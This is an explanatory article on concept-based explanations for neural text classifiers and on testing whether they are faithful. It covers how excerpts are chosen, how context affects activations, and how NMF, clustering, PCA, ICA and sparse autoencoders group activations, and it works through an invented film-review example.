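# Explaining a Text Classifier with Concepts Drawn from Excerpts, and Testing Whether the Explanation Is Faithful

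## What a concept explanation of a text classifier claims

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as sport or business for a news story, spam or not spam for an email, and negative or not negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and have no written rules that a person could look up. A concept explanation is one way to account for their decisions. To produce one, someone collects short excerpts from the data, groups those that the network represents in similar ways, and reports which groups drive its decisions. For a news classifier, one group might hold lines of match statistics, and the explanation would be that such lines push an article towards "sport".

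People use these explanations to find faults in a classifier, to look for bias, or to justify a decision to someone it affects. The explanations can mislead partly because they are pleasant to read. A group of excerpts can make sense to a reader and still have little to do with how the network decides.

### Encoder, head and activation

The classifier splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers, called its activation, which also depends on the surrounding words. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) examined a news classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model in which each token's activation has 768 numbers.

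Classifying a whole text requires one activation for the text rather than one per token. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) take this activation from a single token position, where information about the whole text has collected by the later layers. In BERT-type networks, this is the position of a special marker that stands for the whole input. In language models that generate text one token at a time, it is the position of the token just before the label.

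Pick a layer, and the classifier falls into two parts. The encoder is everything up to that layer, and it turns text into an activation. The head is everything after it, and it turns the activation into a class. If *h* is the encoder, *g* the head and *x* the text, the classifier *f* is

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)).

The network has no built-in place for the cut, so the user has to choose one. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, cut at the penultimate layer, which leaves only a short last step to the head. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start at the layer nearest the output and move back until the user is satisfied, because later layers hold more abstract concepts and earlier layers more specific ones. The explanation does not cover the encoder. A late cut therefore leaves out most of the processing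 that turns words into a judgement, though it gives a head simple enough to check by arithmetic.

### Directions and groups of excerpts

In this field, a concept is usually a direction in the space of activations, written as a list with as many numbers as the activation. Multiplying the two lists position by position and adding the products gives the concept score, which measures how strongly the concept is present in a text. For an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the score is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Yeh and colleagues use this score as a measure of closeness and set every value below a threshold to zero, because a low value means only that the concept is absent.

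Le Bail and colleagues recount that researchers tried interpreting the 768 numbers one at a time and found that a single number often responded to several unrelated things. Directions that combine many numbers tend to be easier to interpret.

Other definitions are more general. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any function that gives an input a value between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a "virtual neuron", a function that turns an activation into one number, which is positive when the concept is present. On all these definitions, a concept is a rule for scoring texts, and it has no name or meaning in words until somebody supplies one.

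To find out what the direction responds to, one can score every excerpt in the data and read those with the highest scores. One can also cluster excerpts whose activations lie close together and treat each cluster as a concept. This second procedure comes from work on images. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) describes how earlier researchers clustered the activations of image patches and traced each cluster back to its patches, which might show car tyres, windows or headlights. Clauses or sentences can take the place of patches, although there is more than one sensible way to divide a text.

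Both procedures extract concepts from the activations without a user specifying them. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) instead has the user define a concept in advance with a set of examples, again mainly for image classifiers. This guarantees that the concept has a known meaning, but the user has to think of it first.

### Word scores and rationales

Attribution, the more familiar way to explain a text classifier, gives each word of one input an importance score. Some methods mask words and measure how much the output changes; others compute how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) give an example from *Interpreto*, a software library for explaining language models. An emotion classifier predicts joy for the sentence "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", and the word "thrilled" contributes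 most to that prediction.

Word scores are useful, but Li and colleagues point out that they show which words the model relies on, not how the model uses them. The model might treat "thrilled" as a word for happiness or as part of a stock phrase from product announcements, and the word's score would be the same either way.

A rationale is a selection of words from one input that is meant to suffice for the prediction on that input. The idea in this form goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which used beer reviews in which drinkers rated look, smell and other aspects separately. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, the rationale might be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". One part of the network, the generator, picks words, and a second part predicts the rating from those words alone. The network is trained without examples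 of which words to pick. Training penalises errors in the rating, every word selected, and every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours short, unbroken phrases.

Attributions and rationales are closely related. An attribution scores every word, whereas a rationale selects some words without scoring them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that people commonly turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the highest-scoring words. Both explain one input at a time, so a reader with rationales for a thousand reviews has to notice that four hundred of them contain the same complaint. A concept explanation groups such similarities for the reader. It can list the concepts that matter for a whole class and then show which of them are present in a given text.

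Poché and colleagues illustrate the difference with a debugging scenario. A practitioner studies an emotion classifier that makes mistakes. The highlighted words look plausible but do not explain the errors. Computing concepts class by class suggests that the classifier does not separate "fear" well from "sadness", and further checks trace the problem to inconsistent class numbering across the data sources. The scenario is a demonstration and does not show how often concepts succeed where word scores fail. The two approaches can also be combined. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) first find concepts, then mask the words of a single text one by one to see which carry each concept.

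A post hoc method, such as COCKATIEL, explains an already trained classifier without changing it. A built-in method is a classifier designed to predict through the concepts it shows.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can be either one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the real basis for it. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

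An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show which words the model used.

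Practitioners still break several rules for testing whether an explanation is faithful. Human ratings measure only plausibility, since people who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing an explanation with correct answers does not test faithfulness either, because the explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. In the 2016 work on beer reviews, 96% of the words that the best version of the network selected for a beer's look were in sentences that people had marked as being about its look, against 81% for a rival method. That is a good result for plausibility, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of faithfulness. Methods with built-in explanations also need testing, and Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody has to verify.

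They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. Every explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always differ on some inputs, and it is more sensible to ask how faithful the explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Six years later, researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the words in a rationale and checks whether the prediction stays the same; another deletes those words and checks whether it changes. Suppose a review calls a film both boring and tedious, and either word is enough for the classifier to make its prediction. The rationale "boring" then passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness in general leaves choices open, which an evaluator has to settle by asking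 what the explanation claims about the model. They consider only attributions and rationales, but the advice suits concepts at least as well, because a concept explanation makes more than one claim.

### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose an analyst reports that a film-review classifier bases its decisions on two concepts, "complaints about pace" and "praise for the cast". The analyst is claiming that the two concepts together contain the information needed for the decision, that the classifier uses each of them, and that the names and excerpts describe them correctly. Each claim needs its own test because it can be false when the others are true.

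Le Bail and colleagues test three properties of concept explanations for text classifiers separately. They rebuild the activation from the concepts and count how many decisions stay the same. They remove one concept from the activation, which is called ablation, and observe how the output changes. They also measure how similar in meaning the sentences that share a concept are. Across seven language models and four datasets, their proposed method gave concepts with clearer single meanings but ranked second for influence on the decisions, so which method ranked best depended on the measure.

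Yeh and colleagues use a simple logical argument to show that each concept in a set can matter to a model's output even when the set is not enough to determine it. Suppose three features are each present or absent with equal chance, independently of one another, and a model answers yes when an odd number of them are present. Every feature matters on every input, because flipping any one of them reverses the answer. Yet someone who knows only two of the three can predict the answer no better than chance. An analyst who had found only those two could correctly call them important but should not offer them as the explanation.

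There is better evidence that a network can carry information without using it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT at its original task of predicting words. A simple classifier could tell with 85% accuracy from BERT's activations whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they instead removed information about fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 56.5%. So the layer held both kinds of information, but only the part-of-speech information affected the output from there on. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later found the original removal technique imprecise and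 recommends two cleaner ones. This is a reason to distrust the exact size of the drops, but it matters less for the phrase result, where accuracy did not drop. BERT was predicting words rather than classifying text, but part of the activation can also have no effect on the output of a text classifier's head.

Showing that a classifier uses a concept dimension does not establish what the dimension means. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which describes a built-in method for text, states that ablation tests whether the head relies on a dimension but does not prove that the dimension is a clean concept with one meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the sentences that most strongly activate one number in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia,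 they began with dates and reported events. In novels, they described people taking documents and business cards out of briefcases and pockets. Each set looked coherent, but each suggested a different name for what the number represents.

Worse, random directions did just as well. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and in 80% of the lists for BERT's own numbers, against 14% for sentences drawn at random. A coherent list of top excerpts is therefore weak evidence that the network has a matching concept, although BERT had no classification task here and a network trained for one may organise its activations differently. Excerpts also lose their context, so a snippet pasted in on its own may not produce the score it had inside its article, as Kerrigan and colleagues observed when researchers tried out their tool.

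Evaluators have given the three claims unequal attention. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues criticize existing metrics for assessing concepts as mathematical objects and neglecting how readers are to understand them. Kumar and Ahuja found the opposite problem among image classifiers, where many explanations are visually compelling but do not reproduce what the model computes.

### A small invented example

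The following classifier is invented, and small enough that a reader can later factorise its activations into concepts and ablate those concepts by hand. It sorts excerpts from film reviews into "negative" and "not negative". Its encoder turns each excerpt into an activation of three numbers. Its head subtracts 3 from the first number to get the score for "negative", and the classifier predicts "negative" when that score is above zero.

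| | Excerpt | Activation | Score for "negative" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | "the plot drags on forever" | (4, 2, 0) | 1 | negative |
| e2 | "so boring I checked my watch" | (6, 3, 0) | 3 | negative |
| e3 | "directed by a newcomer from Lyon" | (0, 2, 4) | −3 | not negative |
| e4 | "starring two well-known comedians" | (0, 3, 6) | −3 | not negative |
| e5 | "a tedious script despite its famous cast" | (4, 3, 2) | 1 | negative |
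| e6 | "a little slow, with a cameo by the director" | (2, 3, 4) | −1 | not negative |

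## Choosing and cutting the excerpts

The first steps in finding concepts are to choose the texts, cut them into excerpts and obtain an activation for each excerpt. These steps limit which concepts can be found. For example, single words are unlikely to yield the concept "complaints about pace", and film reviews provide no evidence of how a classifier treats product reviews.

The usual post hoc method for text comes from COCKATIEL, which Jourdan and colleagues adapted in 2023 from a method for image classifiers. The user cuts excerpts from the data, runs each one through the encoder, and breaks the resulting activations down into a small number of concepts. The user then ranks the concepts by their influence on the output and finds the words that express each one. Jourdan and colleagues applied the method mainly to beer and film review classifiers built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

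### Which texts to draw from

COCKATIEL takes excerpts only from texts that the classifier assigns to the class under study, whatever their correct label. Excerpts from a review that the classifier misclassifies as negative therefore belong in the pool for "negative". In the Interpreto library this restriction is optional. Poché and colleagues recommend it because it gives "better, more specific concepts", but this is the developers' practical advice, not a measured result.

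The restriction can mislead an analyst. In the invented film-review example, the pool for "negative" would hold only e1, e2 and e5. The famous cast in e5 would be the pool's only mention of the people behind a film, and an analyst could easily take it for part of the complaint. With all six excerpts in the pool, the analyst could see that such mentions are common in texts the classifier does not call negative. The class also belongs to the whole text, so a long negative review's sentences about the plot, the running time and the seats in the cinema all enter the pool.

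The choice of dataset can matter even more, as work on image models shows. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier with two collections of labelled images, using the same explanation methods for both. The main concepts behind the prediction "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and plaything and road with the other. The paper also used each collection to label 123 individual units of the network. Sixty units received very different labels, including one that was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

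Ramaswamy and colleagues also learned a direction for each of 32 concepts from each collection. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, yet they detected the concept reasonably well. The researchers suspect that the directions differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. The methods they studied rely on concepts that people have labelled in advance, so some of the disagreement comes from which labels were available. Methods that discover concepts from excerpts avoid this problem, but they too can find only concepts that are present in the pool.

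The closest evidence for text comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that excerpts from different corpora led to different names for the same number in BERT's activation. Across four corpora, they counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per number. Part of the reason is that each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, so the top excerpts from different corpora come from different regions even when they lie along the same direction. Within a single corpus, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the number increased in 23% to 30% of the cases they checked. This held in both novels and a set of Wikipedia passages in only 7.4% of cases.

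Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore separate directions that have a meaning across all datasets from directions that have one only within a particular dataset. The second kind can be good enough for explaining a classifier. A concept that holds only among film reviews is adequate for a classifier used only on film reviews, but it becomes a problem when the classifier is applied to other text.

A poor choice of dataset can also leave out concepts, and a reader couldn't tell from the resulting list because the remaining concepts would still make sense. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation from a few active features out of many. On a different large text collection, a significant share of the features were less active, but those that did activate were about as easy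 to interpret as before.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing data that resemble the classifier's training data, and Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing any interpretation on several datasets. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that future methods start with a small dataset and add texts likely to contain new concepts. For a classifier already in use, the obvious starting point is a sample of the texts it now receives, which may have come to differ from its training data.

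### How long an excerpt should be

Jourdan and colleagues want an excerpt to be long enough to express an idea and short enough to express only one. They propose keeping the whole text, splitting it into sentences of at least six words, or splitting it into clauses. Their published results use whole texts and sentences. They set the six-word minimum because the beer reviews contain many short sentences with very simple descriptions, which would not convey the more complex ideas behind a concept. They reject excerpts of one or two words because the meaning is usually too unfocused to explain anything.

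That last reason is about readers, and nobody tested it on the classifier. It still makes sense, because the word "slow" from e6, read alone, could come from a complaint about pace, praise for a slow-burning thriller or a remark about the projector. The minimum itself is more arbitrary, since it would exclude e1, "the plot drags on forever", which has only five words but is as clear a complaint as any in the example. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their cutting rules empirically and that other data may need different ones.

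Excerpts that are too long mix several ideas. Even e5, "a tedious script despite its famous cast", contains a complaint and a fact about the actors, and a whole review may contain dozens of each. A demonstration by Poché and colleagues shows what can happen when the excerpts are whole articles. They used AG News, a collection of news articles in four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology), extracted 20 concepts per class from a sample of 1,000 articles, and had a language model name the concepts. One of the most important concepts for "world" was labeled "Recurring topics and formal reporting language", which would fit almost any news article. The length of the excerpts may not be the only cause, because the sample was small and a small language model wrote the label. Poché and colleagues say there is no way yet to tell whether an uninterpretable concept results from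 the classifier, the concept extraction or the naming.

Near-duplicates are a separate problem because a method that fits concepts to the whole pool counts every copy. If a news agency's closing line appears in 200 articles, the method may devote a concept to it, and that concept's top excerpts will look coherent only because they are all the same sentence. Measuring the longest run of tokens that two excerpts share can reveal this. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used this measure to check that newly written test texts were not copies of old ones. Among the original snippets for the same feature, 3.7% of pairs shared a run of five or more tokens, so a concept with a much higher figure is worth checking. Deleting the duplicates is risky because the classifier may really have learned to rely on the repeated line. It is better to show the line once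 and state how often it occurs.

### From tokens to one activation per excerpt

Most excerpts have several tokens, each with its own activation. The documentation for Interpreto's *ModelWithSplitPoints*, the component that splits a classifier into encoder and head, lists six ways to handle this. The user can take the activation of the single summary token, of every token, or of every token except the special markers that the software adds. The other three options pool the token activations over each word, each sentence or the whole text. Pooling averages the activations by default, but the user can choose the sum or the largest value in each position instead.

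For classification, the documentation strongly recommends the summary token. The head of a BERT-type classifier takes this token's activation as input, so the concepts describe the activation that leads to the decision. But each input has only one summary token, so the user has to feed a sentence to the encoder by itself to get its summary activation, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with more than 600,000 sentences. Pooling a sentence's tokens after the encoder has processed the whole document keeps the context, but it produces an average that the head never receives.

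Averaging can also dilute a strong signal, such as two strongly indicative words in a thirty-word sentence. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) compared ways of detecting sparse autoencoder concepts and found that relying on the strongest token activations worked better than the alternatives on text datasets and about as well as averaging on image datasets.

The remaining option is to treat each token as a unit and show it with its surroundings. Kerrigan and colleagues do this in SAEfarer, their tool for exploring text classifiers. For an AG News classifier, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features, of which eight are active for any one token. When a feature is active on a token, SAEfarer displays that token and a few on either side. The objection to one-word units is weaker here, because the token's activation reflects the rest of the article. Filler tokens, which bring short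 texts up to a common length, can end up in the pool with the real words, and Kerrigan and colleagues list ignoring them as one possible improvement.

### The same words alone and in their document

A token's activation depends on the words around it, so an excerpt can have a different activation by itself than inside its document. This is the main risk in working with excerpts, and it affects COCKATIEL and SAEfarer in opposite ways.

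In COCKATIEL, the encoder processes each excerpt in isolation, so the reader sees exactly the text that the encoder processed. But the classifier's normal inputs are whole reviews, and a concept built this way may describe how the classifier treats isolated sentences, which it never receives in use. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, raise a similar objection to explanations that delete words from a text, because the resulting texts are unlike anything the BERT-based classifier was built to handle. Cutting a sentence from a review also deletes most of the text, but the sentence is still grammatical, so the objection carries less weight than it does for random sets of words. It does not apply if the classifier's normal inputs are single sentences.

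SAEfarer's encoder processes the whole article, but the user sees only a snippet. Kerrigan and colleagues had five doctoral students who work on interpretability each spend half an hour using the tool to explore the AG News classifier. A common request was to see the whole article. Some participants found features with high error rates where the classifier's errors seemed reasonable from the snippets. Without the full text, they could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Other snippets had too little context to show what the feature represented. Pasting a snippet into the tool's test box also did not reliably reproduce the feature's activation.

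The pilot is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but it doesn't show how often, because it had only five students and did not count the snippets that failed in this way. Some participants also doubted the quality of the sparse autoencoder, and a poor autoencoder could make features hard to reproduce for other reasons.

Tian and colleagues measured how many features stop responding reliably when the surrounding text is cut, though they studied language models that generate text, not classifiers. They recorded which features responded to tokens in passages of 128 tokens, cut out each of these tokens with ten tokens on either side, and ran the snippets again. They kept a feature only if at least 90% of its snippets still activated it. This rule excluded an average of 35% of features in a group of smaller sparse autoencoders. In a group of larger ones, it excluded 51% when there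 were about 65,000 features in total and 79% when there were about a million.

The rule is strict, since two failures among a feature's fifteen snippets are enough to exclude it. The percentages should not be applied to classifiers, and there is no simple way to adjust them. In the models that Tian and colleagues studied, a token's activation depends only on the words before it. In BERT-type classifiers it also depends on the words after it, so a cut on either side can change the result. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a snippet keeps its activation when it is cut from its document.

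A feature's name can make it harder to see how much the feature depends on context. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) ask whether automatically written descriptions could have this effect.

### Scoring each excerpt twice

Anyone with access to the encoder can check for this by scoring each of a concept's top excerpts twice, first running the excerpt alone and then running the full document. Each time, they pool the activations of the excerpt's tokens and compute the concept score. The pooling has to be the same both times, so that only the context differs.

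If the method uses the summary token, an excerpt inside a document has no summary activation of its own. The user can instead score the document with and without the excerpt and see how far the concept score falls. COCKATIEL's last step does this for words and clauses. Deleting the excerpt leaves an unusual text, so a surprising result is worth repeating with a neutral sentence in the excerpt's place.

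Suppose the candidate concept in the film-review example is the direction (1, 0, 0). Its score is simply the first number in the activation, the one that the head uses. Suppose also that the encoder pools over the words of the excerpt, whether they stand alone or in a review. The invented scores might then look like this:

| Excerpt | Review in which it occurs | Score alone | Score in place |
|---|---|---|---|
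| "the plot drags on forever" | "The plot drags on forever and the ending is no better." | 4 | 4 |
| "the plot drags on forever" | "Nobody could complain that the plot drags on forever." | 4 | 1 |
| "I have never laughed so much in my life" | "The hero's death should break your heart. I have never laughed so much in my life." | 0 | 4 |

In the second row, cutting by clause removed the negation. A reader who saw the excerpt in a list of complaints would think it belonged there, although the classifier detects little complaint in the full review. Cutting by sentence would have kept "Nobody could complain that", but it would not have fixed the third row, where the previous sentence turns apparent praise into mockery. The encoder needs text from outside the sentence to detect this kind of sarcasm.

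The check only compares two activations, so it does not show whether the classifier interprets the text correctly. A classifier that ignores negation might give a score of 4 in both of the first two rows. The excerpt would then pass, as it should, because it would fairly represent what the classifier responds to. The analyst would still want to know that the classifier treats a denial as a complaint, so it helps to read the full review next to the scores.

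The simplest summary for a whole concept is the share of its top excerpts that still count as examples of it in their documents. Tian and colleagues' 90% is one possible threshold, though they chose it to filter features for an experiment, not to approve explanations. If many excerpts fail, the analyst can extract the concepts again from activations computed in context. Printing the surrounding text beside each excerpt helps the reader but does not fix a concept built from isolated sentences.

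## Grouping excerpts into concepts from the model's activations

The excerpts' activations form a table with one row per excerpt and one column per position in the activation. For 1,000 excerpts and a BERT-type classifier, the table has 1,000 rows and 768 columns. The analyst then looks for a small set of concepts that accounts for most of the table. The available methods optimise different things, so they can produce different concepts from the same table.

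### Non-negative matrix factorisation

COCKATIEL uses non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF. Call the table of activations *A*. The user chooses a number of concepts, *r*, and NMF looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, whose product comes as close as possible to *A*:

minimise ½‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², where no number in *U* or *W* may be negative.

The expression in bars is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *A* and those of the product *UW*ᵀ. Each column of *W* is a concept, a direction with as many numbers as an activation. Each row of *U* holds one excerpt's concept scores, which are the amounts of each direction to add to rebuild that excerpt's activation. The ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of *W* so that *U* can be multiplied by it.

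The six activations in the film-review example factor exactly into two directions, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2):

| | Excerpt | Activation | Score on (2, 1, 0) | Score on (0, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | "the plot drags on forever" | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| e2 | "so boring I checked my watch" | (6, 3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| e3 | "directed by a newcomer from Lyon" | (0, 2, 4) | 0 | 2 |
| e4 | "starring two well-known comedians" | (0, 3, 6) | 0 | 3 |
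| e5 | "a tedious script despite its famous cast" | (4, 3, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| e6 | "a little slow, with a cameo by the director" | (2, 3, 4) | 1 | 2 |

For e5, the sum is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 2) = (4, 3, 2). NMF gives the directions only as numbers, but someone reading the excerpts would probably call the first "dull" and the second "cast and crew".

These scores differ from the products of activation and direction described earlier. Multiplying e3's activation by the "dull" direction gives 2, although e3 contains no complaint, because the "dull" and "cast and crew" directions both have a 1 in the middle position. NMF gives e3 a score of 0 for "dull" because "cast and crew" accounts for all of e3's activation. To score a new excerpt, the user keeps *W* fixed and finds the non-negative scores that best rebuild the excerpt's activation. An excerpt with activation (2, 2, 2) would score 1 on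 each concept.

The size of a score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the "dull" direction to (4, 2, 0) and halving its scores leaves the product unchanged, so we can't tell which of two concepts is stronger by comparing a 3 for one with a 2 for the other. Jourdan and colleagues compare scores only within a concept, and they treat a concept as present when its score is in the top 10% for that concept. They found that this gave accurate explanations that were easy to interpret. But the 10% cutoff makes every concept look equally common, whether it occurs in half the reviews or one in a hundred.

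### Why the activations must be non-negative

Because *U* and *W* have no negative entries, NMF can rebuild an excerpt only by adding concept directions together, not by using one to cancel part of another. This tends to produce concepts that act as parts of a text, and it leaves many scores at exactly zero.

The restriction also means that NMF cannot reproduce negative numbers, because a sum of products of non-negative numbers is never negative. If an activation contains −2, the closest NMF can come is 0. Activations in BERT-type models contain many negative numbers, so Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, after the first layer of the classification head. They factorised the resulting activations, which are close to the model's output.

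Adding a ReLU slightly changes the classifier, so anyone explaining a system already in use would have to check that the change doesn't affect its decisions, or retrain it and explain the new version. Semi-NMF avoids this problem by allowing negative numbers in the directions while keeping the scores non-negative. Poché and colleagues include it in Interpreto alongside ordinary NMF.

Even an exact factorisation may not be unique. Typical algorithms start from a guess and improve *U* and *W* in turn, and different guesses can lead to different answers. The six excerpts above have only one solution with two concepts, apart from changes of order and scale, because e1 to e4 each contain a single concept and so fix the two directions.

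The pool for "negative" alone (e1, e2 and e5) still determines the "dull" direction. The other direction could be (0, 1, 2), e5's activation (4, 3, 2), or anything in between, and the reconstruction would still be perfect. One run might therefore produce a concept about cast and crew, and another a concept about tedious scripts with famous casts. Mixed excerpts alone do not contain enough information to separate the ideas in them.

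### Clustering

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods for explaining image classifiers minimise the same reconstruction error and differ only in the restrictions they place on the two tables. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) makes the same point about most methods that find concepts without labels. The argument is about tables of activations, so it applies unchanged to text.

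K-means is the most restrictive method. It puts each excerpt in exactly one group and represents it by the group's average activation. With two groups, it puts e1, e2 and e5 in one, whose average is about (4.7, 2.7, 0.7), and e3, e4 and e6 in the other, whose average is about (0.7, 2.7, 4.7).

But e5 and e6 each contain both a complaint and a mention of the people behind the film. Hard clustering puts each excerpt in only one group, so it would treat e5 only as a complaint and e6 only as a remark about cast and crew. The explanation would then ignore the words "a little slow" in e6. Adding groups for mixtures would not solve this, because 20 concepts can form 190 pairs.

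Clustering does have advantages. Each excerpt appears in only one list, which makes the result easy to read, and a group average is usually close to activations the classifier produces.

*Hierarchical clustering* starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges two groups, which gives a tree that the user can cut at any level. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) applied it to the activations of individual words in context, using the squared distance between activations. The researchers cut the tree at 1,000 groups, aiming to avoid having many groups with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words.

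*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) adapts the method to classifiers by treating each sentence's summary token as one more word, so a group may contain words, sentences, or both. Each step merges the two groups whose merger least increases the total spread within groups (Ward's criterion). Each item still belongs to only one group at any level of the tree, so the tree does not solve the problem of mixed excerpts.

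### Singular value decomposition and independent components

Singular value decomposition (SVD) allows negative numbers and requires the directions to be at right angles. No other method that adds up directions has a smaller reconstruction error for the same number of concepts. Principal component analysis (PCA) applies SVD after subtracting the average activation.

In the film-review example, SVD finds the directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The six excerpts score 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3 on the first and 2, 3, −2, −3, 1 and −1 on the second. Together the two directions reproduce every activation exactly, as NMF did, but the concepts are different. The first is present in every excerpt and would be hard to name. The second places complaints and cast and crew at opposite ends, although a review can contain both. PCA finds the same two directions in the reverse order.

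PCA has another weakness when all the excerpts come from one class. Fel and colleagues point out that it can miss a concept that is equally strong in every example, as the dog's head might be in pictures of dogs, because subtracting the average removes it. If every review in a pool of negative reviews complained about pace equally strongly, PCA could overlook the complaint.

They also compared the methods on three image networks. On one of them, ResNet50, PCA had a relative reconstruction error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. PCA left none of the scores at zero, while NMF left 44% at zero and k-means 95%. NMF was thus only slightly less accurate than PCA, and its concepts were absent from many images. The figures may differ for text.

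Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, so that knowing an excerpt's score on one doesn't help predict its score on another. This makes sense if the underlying ideas vary independently, but in film reviews they often don't. For example, complaints about pace and complaints about length tend to come together. ICA also has no mechanism for setting scores to zero. When Le Bail and colleagues used it on text classifiers, every concept was active to some degree in every text, so an analyst would need to choose a threshold to decide which texts contain a concept.

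### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns the scores and the directions with a small network. In the common top-*k* version, it turns an activation *a* into scores *z* and then into a reconstruction *â*:

*z* = TopK(*Ea* + *b*),  *â* = *Dz* + *c*.

*E* and *D* are tables of learned weights, and *b* and *c* are learned constants. The columns of *D* are the concept directions. TopK keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between *a* and *â*, often with an extra term to revive features that no longer activate on any input.

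The autoencoder can describe a mixed excerpt, as NMF can, if *k* is at least the number of concepts in the mixture. With *k* = 1, e5 would again have to be grouped as either a complaint or a remark about the cast. Unlike NMF, the autoencoder accepts negative activations and can score a new text without solving another optimisation problem.

It can also have more features than the activation has numbers, which helps when a layer represents many ideas but only a few occur in any one text. Le Bail and colleagues used twice as many features as numbers, with ten active per text. Their datasets had only 12,000 to 120,000 training texts, so the network was trained on the same texts many times. They believe this repetition is why some features activated on a large part of the dataset, which was one of the faults they observed.

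### Adding the classifier's predictions

None of the methods so far uses the head, so they find concepts that help rebuild the activation, even if those concepts don't affect the head's output. If the user asks for a single concept in the film-review example, the direction with the smallest reconstruction error is (1, 1, 1), with a total squared error of 56. The activations rebuilt from it have first numbers of 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3. None of these exceeds the 3 that the head subtracts, so the head would classify all six excerpts as "not negative" and misclassify the three complaints.

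The direction (1, 0, 0) has a squared error of 116, more than twice as large, but it reproduces every decision because the head uses only the first number. Four methods take the predictions into account during training so they can favour such directions.

**ConceptSHAP**, from Yeh and colleagues, trains a set of directions together with a two-layer network that turns concept scores back into an activation. The original head then makes a prediction from that activation. Training rewards a high probability for the correct label, without changing the classifier itself. A further term pulls each direction towards its nearest excerpts, so that its top excerpts have something in common, and pushes the directions apart from one another. (The name strictly refers to a score for each concept's contribution, but researchers commonly use it for the whole method.)

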